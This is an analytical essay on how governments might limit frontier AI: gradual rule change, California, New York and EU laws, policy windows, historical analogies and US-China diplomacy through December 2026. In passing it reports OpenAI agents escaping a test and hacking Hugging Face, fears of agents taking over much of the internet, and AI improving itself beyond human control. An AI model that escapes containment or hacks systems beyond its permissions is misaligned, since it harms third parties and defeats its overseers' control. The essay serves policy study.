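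Suppose again that an industry's resistance starts at 20 and grows by 10 a year, while the government's capacity is 45. If capacity never changes, the government can adopt the limit only through year 2. If backlash adds 6 points of capacity a year, it can do so through year 6, when resistance is 80 and capacity is 81. If backlash adds 10 points or more a year, resistance never exceeds capacity. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate that the speed of the backlash matters as much as the speed of the buildout.

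In disputes over where companies can build, opposition to the industry clearly grew during 2026. Build American AI, an affiliate of Leading the Future, spent heavily in Ohio in response, but the local restrictions there passed anyway. For this kind of limit, the fourth premise looks wrong for now.

Public concern about AI itself has not risen steadily with investment. In Pew's surveys, the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. It was still about 50% in June 2025, although spending on data centers had grown sharply. People seem to have reacted more to a product they could use than to the investment behind it.

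Opposition to construction may also fade once construction slows. The economist Anthony Downs argued in 1972 that the public often loses interest in a problem after learning how much it would cost to solve, even if the problem remains. If AI companies stopped building because investors lost confidence, fewer towns would have a project to fight, but the companies would still have data centers to defend and debts to repay.

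## Gradual routes to limits: layering, drift and conversion

The backlash against data centers may never lead to a decisive vote on frontier AI, but rules can change a great deal without one. Britain's Labour Party, founded in 1900, wanted to abolish the House of Lords, an unelected chamber of hereditary peers, but never did. Instead, a Liberal government cut the chamber's powers in 1911, a Conservative one let in members appointed for life in 1958, and a Labour one had removed most of the hereditary peers by 2000. The Lords survived and became a defender of civil liberties.

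James Mahoney and Kathleen Thelen argue in *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change* that the people who write a rule can't foresee every situation and that others have to interpret and enforce it, so its defenders have to keep working to preserve it. They also read the research on path dependence as suggesting that lock-in is rare. If they are right, the AI industry could defeat every proposal for a pause and still end up under much tighter rules.

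### Four ways that rules change

Mahoney and Thelen use four types of change that Thelen had set out with Wolfgang Streeck in 2005.

| Type | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Displacement | New rules replace the old ones | Markets in China gradually drew people away from state-controlled arrangements |
| Layering | Legislators add new rules beside the old ones | European conservatives could not dismantle public pensions, so they added voluntary private ones |
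| Drift | The rules stay the same while the world changes, so their effects change | Japan's ruling party did not move enough seats to the growing cities, which gave rural voters extra weight |
| Conversion | The rules stay the same, but people put them to a new use | US officials and judges turned a weak 1964 law on job discrimination into a strong one |

The type of gradual change to expect depends on how easily defenders of the existing rules can block a change and how much discretion people have in applying those rules.

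| | Little discretion | Much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong veto** | Layering | Drift |
| **Weak veto** | Displacement | Conversion |

Defenders with a strong veto can block the repeal of a rule and can usually stop officials from openly putting it to a new use, but they often can't stop additions to it. A veto also doesn't prevent drift, because it can only block action, and keeping a rule effective as the world changes requires action. Where defenders are weak, challengers can replace a rigid rule or reinterpret a flexible one.

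The job discrimination law fits the table awkwardly, since American politics has many veto points. But Mahoney and Thelen allow for groups that are powerful over one institution and weak over another. Courts can reinterpret a law without Congress's approval, and a bill to reverse them then faces the same obstacles as any other.

### New layers in California, New York and the EU

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most powerful AI models to test them, undergo yearly audits and be able to shut them down promptly (Moses 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A year later he signed SB 53, a frontier AI law that analysts for the California Assembly had called "much narrower than its predecessor".

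California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish and follow a safety framework, summarize their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a model, and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally. Every frontier developer has to report a critical safety incident within 15 days. The legislature noted that the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily. SB 53 was easy to accept because it mostly made an existing practice mandatory, but a company that ignores its own framework now breaks the law.

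New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. According to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the act gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. It also creates an office in the state's financial regulator that can write further rules, including new reporting duties, while California gave its agencies no comparable power.

New York's RAISE Act originally covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million of computing to train, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Governor Kathy Hochul thought the bill lacked "adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), and negotiated a switch to California's definitions. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026)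 counts Illinois as the third state with a law of this kind. Each state that copies the approach makes it more familiar to the next. But if several states share a flawed definition, each legislature has to correct it separately.

The European Union added to its AI Act a ban on AI "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photographs of people into fake nudes. The ban took effect on December 2, 2026. Few frontier developers depend on such images for their income, so most had little reason to fight it.

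### Old laws put to new uses

Governments can also restrict AI with laws that predate it. Product liability law makes manufacturers pay for injuries from defective goods. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother sue the chatbot company Character.AI over her son's suicide, and treated its app as a product under that law. If other courts agree, developers will have to consider the cost of lawsuits before they release a model. But courts award damages only after an injury, and no company could pay for a large enough catastrophe.

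In consumer protection, the Federal Trade Commission has had authority over "unfair or deceptive" business practices since 1938. In 2023 it used this authority to bar the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition for five years. In 2024 it issued an order against Rytr, whose AI tool could write fake product reviews, but it canceled the order under new leadership in December 2025.

Export controls came closer to limiting frontier AI. In January 2025 the Biden administration extended them to the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May, days before companies had to comply. Towns that once used zoning to keep factories away from homes now use it against data centers.

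Conversion is quick because officials have discretion over how to apply existing laws, but their successors can use the same discretion to reverse it. Court rulings tend to last longer than agency decisions because a new president can't simply withdraw them. In 2024 the Supreme Court also told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws, which makes it harder for an agency to extend an old law to AI. Officials can also use old laws to oppose limits on AI, as the Pentagon did when it used supply-chain powers against Anthropic that Congress had designed mainly to counter foreign sabotage.

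### Why drift usually favors the industry

In *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State*, Hacker (2004) explains how opponents of American social programs gained from drift. They seldom managed to cut the programs. But as families faced new risks to their incomes, opponents could leave them less protected just by blocking updates, as they did when they defeated health care reform in the early 1990s.

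AI companies are well placed to do the same, because AI changes much faster than most of the risks Hacker studied. *The Political Effects of Policy Drift* (Galvin and Hacker, 2020) points out that American institutions make it far easier to block an update than to pass one, and that blocking is harder for the public to see. Legislators can protect a rule by building in automatic updates, such as benefit increases tied to inflation.

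California moved away from this kind of protection. A draft of SB 53 analyzed in July 2025 would have let the attorney general update the definition of a large developer by regulation (California Assembly, 2025). Under the final law, the Department of Technology sends the legislature annual recommendations, which the legislature can ignore. The European Commission, by contrast, can change the AI Act's main threshold for the most capable models, 10²⁵ operations, without a new law.

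Drift also provokes opposition. Galvin and Hacker found that it leads people to form new groups, which look for ways around the outdated rule, often in places their opponents don't control. State AI laws are partly a way around Congress. Voters seldom lead such efforts, because they would have to notice that a rule had not been updated.

### A threshold that covers both more and less

A fixed limit on training computation drifts in two directions at once. SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Suppose a leading developer's largest training run uses twice that amount, a smaller rival's uses a tenth as much as the leader's, and both grow fourfold each year. Suppose also that better methods cut the computation needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year. These rates are close to Epoch AI's estimates for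 the early 2020s. The table is in units of 10²⁶ operations, so the law covers anything above 1.

| Year | Leader's largest run | Rival's largest run | Run needed to match the leader's year-0 model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0.2 | 2 |
| 1 | 8 | 0.8 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 32 | 3.2 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 128 | 12.8 | 0.07 |

As training runs grow, the law applies to more developers, and by year 2 it covers the rival's largest model. But in year 1 the rival can match the leader's year-0 model with a run of 0.8, which the law does not cover.

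More generally, if a capability takes *K* operations today, the threshold is *T* and the requirement falls by a factor of *f* each year, a model with that capability can stay under the threshold after

ln(*K*/*T*) / ln *f* years.

For a capability that takes 10²⁷ operations today, that is ln 10 / ln 3, or about 2.1 years.

The second kind of drift matters most if the danger lies in a particular ability, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon, because that ability is just as dangerous when it takes less compute to produce. If the danger lies in the newest and most capable models, a fixed threshold can keep working as long as the largest runs keep growing. Even that is now in doubt, because by Anthropic's count most of the Claude models it released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

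Legislators could lower the threshold every year to keep up with gains in efficiency. In the example, it would have to fall below 7 × 10²⁴ by year 3, so it would cover many more small developers. California's revenue test would exempt them from the heaviest duties, but it would also exempt a small company with a dangerous model. Testing what models can do would avoid both problems, if the government had staff who could run the tests.

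### The EU's Digital Omnibus

The Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the AI Act in force since July 27, 2026, banned nudification apps but also weakened the Act by postponing the duties for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as December 2, 2027, for some systems (a 16-month delay) and August 2, 2028, for others (a 12-month delay).

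Postponement has an effect similar to drift, because AI keeps changing before the duties apply, though it is not strictly drift, since legislators voted to change the dates. Companies may also come to depend on systems that the original rules would have required them to change. The high-risk duties affect businesses in many industries, which had good reason to lobby for more time, while few politicians would want to defend nudification apps. The amendment left the main duties for the most capable general-purpose models in place.

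Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025), in *Governing rapid technological change*, surveyed 29 European AI experts in 2024, few of them from industry. The experts broadly agreed that the AI Act's ability to keep up with technology would depend more on enforcement than on its scope or technical details. If they are right, the delay probably weakens the Act more than the ban strengthens it.

### Stepping stones or half solutions

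A modest policy can satisfy enough people to remove the pressure for a better one, a danger the political scientist Andrea Campbell calls "half solutions". Supporters of small rules often hope instead that they will lead to stronger ones. Some of Medicare's designers, for example, expected it to be the first step toward public health insurance for everyone. Six decades later it still covers mainly older and disabled people, who have less reason to campaign for everyone else now that they are insured.

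The 1964 job discrimination law grew stronger over time. Congress had made it weak more or less deliberately, but it also created an agency whose staff worked with civil rights groups to bring cases to court, and judges read the law broadly. New York's new AI office could also grow stronger by writing rules, but it will get less help from the courts because the RAISE Act doesn't let private citizens sue.

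California offers the best evidence so far. SB 53 looked like a partial solution at first. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that tech industry lobbying weakened the bill. The July 2025 draft required yearly outside audits from 2030, but the final law did not. In 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that state officials said the hack did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting. Most incidents that companies must report involve death, injury or catastrophic damage. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53 and a broader bill, said Governor Newsom had made a mistake by choosing the narrower one.

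But demand for stronger rules grew. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had opposed (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026). In September, Newsom ordered state agencies to draw up new safety plans, reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed (LAist, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). The resulting recommendations appeared in November (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). They would have the state set safety standards, require independent testing throughout a model's development, and allow officials to order an emergency shutdown. The state could also cap the use of AI to design its own successors.

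The hack probably did more than SB 53 to bring this about. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), describes SB 53 as a first step that would produce evidence for later policy, but officials read the law in a way that kept this incident out of its reporting system. SB 53 may still have helped by giving reformers a specific text to amend. None of the recommendations is binding, and Newsom leaves office in January 2027. Moses points out that California still has no safety standard that a model must meet before release.

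California has also begun to create a constituency for stronger rules. One recent law sets up state-approved organizations to verify the safety of AI models, and another requires AI auditors to register from 2029. Neither law requires developers to hire these organizations or auditors, so both groups would profit from one that did.

The state is gaining expertise, but so are the companies. One co-author of *Trust but Verify* now works for the California office that receives incident reports. Another, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-led the earlier California report, has joined Anthropic. Dean Ball, who advised the project and proposed private certifiers for AI, has joined OpenAI.

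Whether a small rule is worth adopting depends partly on how much pressure it relieves and how quickly it builds capacity. Suppose a strong limit faces resistance of 60, and a government's capacity to adopt it is 45. A reporting law satisfies enough voters to cut that capacity to 33, but the law's staff and data then add 5 a year. Capacity rises above its old level in year 3, when it reaches 48, and exceeds the resistance in year 6, when it reaches 63. If resistance also grows by 5 a year or more, capacity never catches up.

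### Routes between countries

Conversion is a weak route internationally, because usually no court or agency can impose a new interpretation of a treaty on governments that object. Governments can still reinterpret their own laws, and those with large markets can set conditions for foreign companies that sell there. Displacement is harder still, since every country that matters would have to accept the new treaty. Drift is easy wherever updating a treaty requires consensus, because a single government can block the change. A treaty with a fixed training threshold could therefore become outdated even faster than a state law.

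Layering is more promising. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 at first required richer countries only to halve their use of the main ozone-destroying chemicals. It also let members tighten the cuts for chemicals already on the list, by a two-thirds vote if necessary, without each country ratifying the change. Adding new chemicals still required ratification. In 1990 members agreed to phase out the original chemicals by 2000.

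An AI treaty could begin with incident reports and common tests, and let members tighten its thresholds in the same way. But chemical companies were more willing to accept deeper cuts because they could sell substitutes for what they gave up. Governments may also consider AI too important to national security to sign a treaty under which they could be outvoted.

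## When a window for limiting frontier AI closes

A treaty that members can tighten later is no use if the governments that matter never sign it, or sign only after the technology has spread beyond their control. People who favor limits on AI often say that a window is closing, but they mean several different things by this. Some kinds of window reopen, while others may not.

### Four ideas behind one word

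The political scientist John Kingdon popularized the term "policy window" in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), which drew on 247 interviews about US health and transportation policy in the late 1970s. Kingdon found that problems, proposals and politics mostly develop separately. Officials notice a problem, specialists refine a proposal that may be years old, and elections change who is in charge. A policy window opens when the three come together and someone presents the proposal as a solution to a current problem. It usually closes soon, because attention fades, key officials leave or nobody has a workable proposal ready. But such windows recur. Presidents Truman, Nixon and Clinton all failed to get a national health insurance plan through Congress before President Obama succeeded with a different plan in 2010.

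A critical juncture is rarer. Giovanni Capoccia and Daniel Kelemen defined it in 2007 as a period in which people's choices are much more likely than usual to affect the outcome, and which is short compared with its consequences, as when a year of negotiation shapes fifty years of policy. They stressed that change need not follow, because people may decide to keep things as they are. Opponents of limits can also shape the outcome. If Congress takes up a federal AI law in 2027, it could create a strong regulator, or it could override state laws and put little in their place.

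David Collingridge, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), described the dilemma behind Callander's race between policymakers and the AI industry. Control is easy before anyone knows a technology's harms, and slow and expensive afterward. The dilemma is a gradual trade-off, with no date on which control becomes impossible. Collingridge advised favoring decisions that are easy to correct later.

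A lock-in threshold is the point at which lock-in sets in, like the unbeatable lead in Arthur's model. Supporters of a limit who miss one of Kingdon's windows may have to wait a few years for another, but if they don't act before a lock-in threshold, they lose the limit unless something outside the process makes it easier to adopt. It is easy to mistake a closed window for a crossed threshold, because a lost election or a fading scandal feels like the loss of a last chance.

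### Adopting a limit and making it work

A limit also has to work once a government adopts it. In March 2023 only a few companies could have trained a model more powerful than GPT-4, so a pause would have been fairly easy to enforce, but no government wanted one. A limit can also win political support too late to be enforced. If a developer publishes a dangerous model's weights, public anger might let a legislature ban the model, but the copies could no longer be recalled.

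Money, jobs and lobbying tend to close the political window, while cheaper computing and published model weights tend to close the technical one. The technical window can also open late. A law requiring safety tests would have achieved little before anyone knew how to test for the dangers it was meant to prevent.

### A worked example

The numbers in this illustration are invented. Suppose a government can adopt a limit when

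*S* > *v* × *K*,

where *S* is support for the limit, *K* is what its opponents have at stake, and *v* is the limit's severity, meaning the share of that stake it threatens. A pause has a severity of 0.5 and a reporting rule has a severity of 0.1.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponents' stake | 100 | 200 | 400 |
| Support | 60 | 80 | 300 |
| Support needed for a pause | 50 | 100 | 200 |
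| **Can a pause pass?** | **Yes** | **No** | **Yes** |
| Support needed for a reporting rule | 10 | 20 | 40 |
| **Can a reporting rule pass?** | **Yes** | **Yes** | **Yes** |

By year 2 the stake has doubled but support has grown by only a third, so a pause is no longer politically possible. In year 3 something, perhaps an accident, raises support to 300, and a pause becomes possible again even though the stake has doubled once more. It would therefore have been wrong to conclude in year 2 that the chance for a pause had gone for good. The reporting rule could have passed in any of these years, so it makes little sense to talk about "the window for AI regulation" without saying which regulation.

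Now suppose support can never exceed 300. The pause then can't pass once the stake exceeds 300 / 0.5 = 600, and the reporting rule can't pass once the stake exceeds 300 / 0.1 = 3,000. If the stake kept doubling, the pause would become impossible in year 4 and the reporting rule in year 6. Without a ceiling on support, a big enough shock could always make either of them possible again.

It is unclear whether such a ceiling exists. No more than 100% of voters can favor a limit, but support also depends on how strongly they feel, which has no obvious maximum. A ceiling is more plausible if most voters come to depend on AI for their wages, pensions or public services, because an accident could then frighten them without making them willing to give up AI. Even with a ceiling, the pause would stay out of reach only while the stake stayed high. An investment bust that cut the stake from 700 to 500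 would put the pause back within reach.

Drafters can also change a limit's severity. A pause that let companies keep improving existing products might threaten only 0.3 of the stake. It would then need support of 60 in year 2, when support is 80.

### Why countries need open windows together

An international limit needs several governments to be ready at once. Suppose American and Chinese politics would each allow a given limit in 40% of years. If the two windows open independently, both are open in 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of years. For five such governments, the figure is about 1%.

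Shared shocks improve these odds, because an accident in one country is news everywhere. Suppose a shock opens both windows in 20% of years, and in the other years each opens independently with a probability of 25%. Each country's window is still open in 40% of years, but both are open in 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25² = 25% of years. Rivalry could lower the odds. A breakthrough in China might make Washington want a joint limit while convincing Beijing that it was winning.

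A government can also use its window to make a conditional promise. Suppose each country's law takes effect only if the other passes a matching one, and expires if that hasn't happened by the end of the following year. Each country then needs an open window only at some point in the same two years. If the windows are independent, each has a 1 − 0.6² = 64% chance of that, and the chance that both do is 41%. Such a law should also meet less resistance at home, since companies face no limits until their foreign rivals do too.

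### CFCs, missiles and the early internet

The Montreal Protocol is the best evidence that an industry's size and age alone do not close the window for limiting it. A General Motors team developed CFCs as refrigerants in 1928, and companies later used them in air conditioners, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer. When 24 governments signed the protocol to limit CFCs in September 1987, Americans owned $135 billion worth of equipment that relied on them, by the industry's estimate.

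Support for limiting CFCs had risen sharply by then. British scientists reported the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985, which alarmed the public before anyone had proved that CFCs caused it. The United States had already banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, so American producers had reason to want similar rules for their foreign rivals. DuPont, the largest producer, accepted the need for international limits in 1986.

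The treaty's design also helped. Its modest first target threatened the industry less than a ban would have. It took effect only after at least 11 countries accounting for two-thirds of world consumption had ratified it, so early signers did not have to act alone. It also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, which made holding out less profitable.

A pause in frontier AI would be harder than cutting CFC production. CFCs brought in only about 2% of DuPont's revenue, while frontier models are most of what OpenAI and Anthropic sell. No government expected CFCs to decide a war. Thirteen years of delay damaged the ozone layer, but cutting CFC production still worked in 1987, whereas a limit on AI might not work after a similar delay.

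Delay did close a window for limiting nuclear weapons. In August 1968 the United States first tested a missile with several warheads that could each hit a different target. Each superpower could watch the other's flight tests from a distance, so a ban on testing would have been fairly easy to verify. In April 1970 the Senate voted 72 to 6 for a resolution urging both sides to suspend deployment. But the American government proposed a ban with on-site inspections, which Moscow had long refused, and the Soviet government proposed one that still allowed testing. The United States deployed the missiles that June, and the Soviet Union tested its own in 1973. After that, a test ban could no longer keep either side from having the weapon, and inspectors would have had to count the warheads inside missiles to verify a limit. A 1993 treaty would have banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles,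 but it never took effect.

The United States had less reason to give up the new missiles while it was ahead, and a country that leads in AI likewise has less reason to accept limits. By the time it loses its lead, the limit that would have been easiest to verify may no longer be possible.

Bommasani and colleagues find a slower failure in the early internet, whose designers wrote its protocols for a small community of people who trusted one another. By 1976, researchers were warning that most operating systems were too complex and disorganized to secure easily. In 1988, a graduate student, Robert Tappan Morris, released a program that was supposed to count the machines on the internet. It spread out of control and compromised 5–10% of them within a day. The government prosecuted Morris but left the underlying weaknesses in place. Bommasani and colleagues argue that those flaws were effectively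 locked in once the internet had become a commercial network with many more companies and users.

That may be slightly too strong, because engineers have since added encryption to most web traffic. But such repairs have taken decades, and many of the weaknesses remain. Bommasani and colleagues also note that AI developers have more control over how they release their systems than the internet's designers had. A company that runs a model on its own servers can still withdraw it.

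### What governments had agreed by December 2026

Washington and Beijing have agreed to talk about AI, but not to limit its development. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed guardrails in Beijing in May 2026 but signed nothing (Stan, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, 2026). When they met again in Washington in September, Xi urged safeguards and Trump resisted curbs (The Business Times, *‘Under human control’*, 2026). They did set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and a dialogue due to meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

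Both governments said the purpose of the dialogue was "to exchange views on risks and benefits" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). The summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026), but analysts told CBS News that the new working groups could still help keep disputes from escalating (*Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). The incident channel might also make a joint limit more likely, because if both governments learn of an accident at the same time, their windows for acting are more likely to overlap.

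Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterward that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Neither side has explained how this would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). In any case, the agreement would restrict how armies use AI and leave companies free to develop it. Bessent also called America's technological lead the best defense against dangerous Chinese models (AsiaOne, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). That same week the Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including those Chinese companies rent in other countries. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

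Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027 and wants the group to produce a "Manchester Compact" on AI. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails: people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers should disclose risks and incidents, independent experts should check how developers manage those risks, and AI should serve the public and stay out of the hands of bad actors. None of the four limits how capable AI may become or how fast companies may develop it. The AI Security Institute is to publish details of new international standards before the Miami meeting, which could make the guardrails more specific.

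The G20 includes both the United States and China, whose support Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, considers necessary. But it works by consensus and its declarations are not legally binding, so each government would still have to pass its own law. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the British government wants common safeguards before it introduces a dedicated AI bill. If the G20 fails to agree, Britain may have missed a favorable moment to legislate at home, a risk that a conditional law would avoid.

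### The bill to ban superintelligence

The strictest proposal before the US Congress is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) reports that it would permanently ban AI that exceeds human cognitive ability or could plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment. It would also pause development of the most advanced systems until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules, and developers would then need federal approval to deploy them. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison. Employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind publicly supported the bill.

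The bill had little chance in the Republican Congress of 2026, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it when the new Congress meets in January 2027. Democratic majorities would help, but a bill like this would normally need 60 votes in the Senate, and overriding a Trump veto would take two-thirds of both chambers. The window for a national pause is therefore probably closed until January 2029, unless Trump changes his mind or an accident changes many votes. Milder limits face the same hurdles but less opposition.

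### What the companies have offered

OpenAI and Anthropic have both called for slower or conditional progress, which would have been surprising two years earlier. When OpenAI proposed common limits in November, it also said, according to Constantin, that it had voluntarily paused training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped from a test, "at a real competitive cost". This is useful evidence against the idea that the buildout has made any pause unaffordable, but weak evidence about a long pause or one that a government imposes on everybody. OpenAI also calls it "imperative to continue building smarter AI".

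Anthropic's chief executive set out a three-step plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). First, outside evaluators would work inside each company with access like an employee's. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress. Third, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step and has since begun working with such evaluators. Amodei noted that some forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult without government support.

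In November, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that legislation include "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement", in which AI builds better AI without people directing it. He still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) questions whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself at all and points out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow.

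| Proposal or agreement | Where it stood in early December 2026 | What it obliges anyone to do |
|---|---|---|
| US–China dialogue and incident channel | Agreed in September | The two governments talk and report incidents |
| US–China understanding on military AI | Announced by Bessent in November | Unclear |
| Manchester Compact | Britain is seeking agreement for 2027 | Nothing yet |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Introduced in September | Nothing unless Congress enacts it |
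| OpenAI's common limits | Proposed in November | Nothing, and no first limit has been named |
| Anthropic's outside evaluators | Work has begun | Anthropic keeps a promise it could withdraw |

Governments have adopted binding rules for frontier developers in California, New York and the EU, but those rules are much milder than a pause.

### Whether to act now or wait

People who think the window is closing usually mean the technical one. In *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, Paz (2025) argues that market dominance, infrastructure and institutional routines can make a course impossible to reverse, so timing matters as much as content. Paz makes this claim about complex systems in general and gives no evidence that AI has reached such a point. After talking to AI companies and the AI Security Institute, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, warned more specifically of a tipping point at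 which AI improves itself in ways people may not be able to control. If that happened, a limit could come too late even with overwhelming public support.

Others expect warning events to reopen the political window. In 1962 a US drug safety bill was in trouble in Congress when Americans learned that the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects abroad. Congress unanimously passed a stronger version within months. Smaller warning events involving AI have already happened. The hack of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents pushed California toward stricter rules, and Amodei gave it as one of two reasons for wanting to slow down. Burnham pointed to a cyberattack on Britain's welfare department that appeared to have used AI tools.

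But a warning helps only if somebody has a proposal ready, as the drug bill's supporters did and the internet's critics in 1988 mostly did not. The accident that serves as the warning also has to be small enough to survive, and waiting for one that persuades people means accepting whatever damage it does. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

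A third group thinks early limits are a mistake. Amodei says they would have been one in 2023, when models were too weak to act coherently in the world or to deceive people in significant ways. He thinks researchers given extra time then would have learned little about the dangers of later models, but that extra time would be much more valuable now. If AI speeds up medicine, delay also means that more people will die, and Amodei mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Early rules may also restrict the wrong thing, as fixed training thresholds have begun to do.

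Whether to act now or wait depends on how fast knowledge improves compared with how fast the chance of passing a limit declines. Suppose a limit proposed today has a 60% chance of passing and would prevent 40% of the expected harm, while a better one proposed next year would prevent 70%. Acting now prevents 24% of the expected harm on average, so waiting is better only if next year's chance of passing is above 24 / 70, or about 34%. Supporters who fail this year can usually try again, which favors an early attempt, but if a weak law would satisfy the public and reduce pressure for a stronger one, that favors waiting.

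### Signs that a window is closing

A bill may fail only because its supporters chose a bad year, so one defeat does not show that a window has closed. Better evidence would be that the same limit became harder to pass while public support for it held steady or grew. A pause will probably become impossible to pass before a reporting duty does, so it would be a particularly bad sign for supporters of limits if legislatures began to reject or repeal reporting duties.

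| What to watch | What closure would look like | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mild state rules | States repeal them or stop adopting them | Three states have frontier AI laws, and California may go further |
| Federal override | Congress blocks state rules without replacing them | Unsettled |
| Voters' dependence on AI | Support for safety rules falls as more incomes rely on AI | Large majorities favored safety rules in 2025 |
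| Chip production | China can make enough advanced chips for frontier training | Bessent thinks China is probably many years behind |
| Published models | Anyone can download the ability a limit was meant to contain | The best open-weight models trail by some months |
| AI-led research | AI builds its successors and people can't check the work | Amodei says AI-driven acceleration began around the summer |

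If China could make all the chips it needs, the United States could no longer slow it by withholding them, but the two countries could still adopt a joint limit. Each published model closes the window only for the abilities it has, so governments can still restrict more capable models that nobody has released.

AI-led research is the hardest of these to observe from outside. Anthropic has proposed that developers publish how much of their research AI performs, how they divide their computing power, and how well people oversee their AI agents. It released its own figures, but those can't show what other companies are doing. A law could require every frontier developer to publish the same figures.
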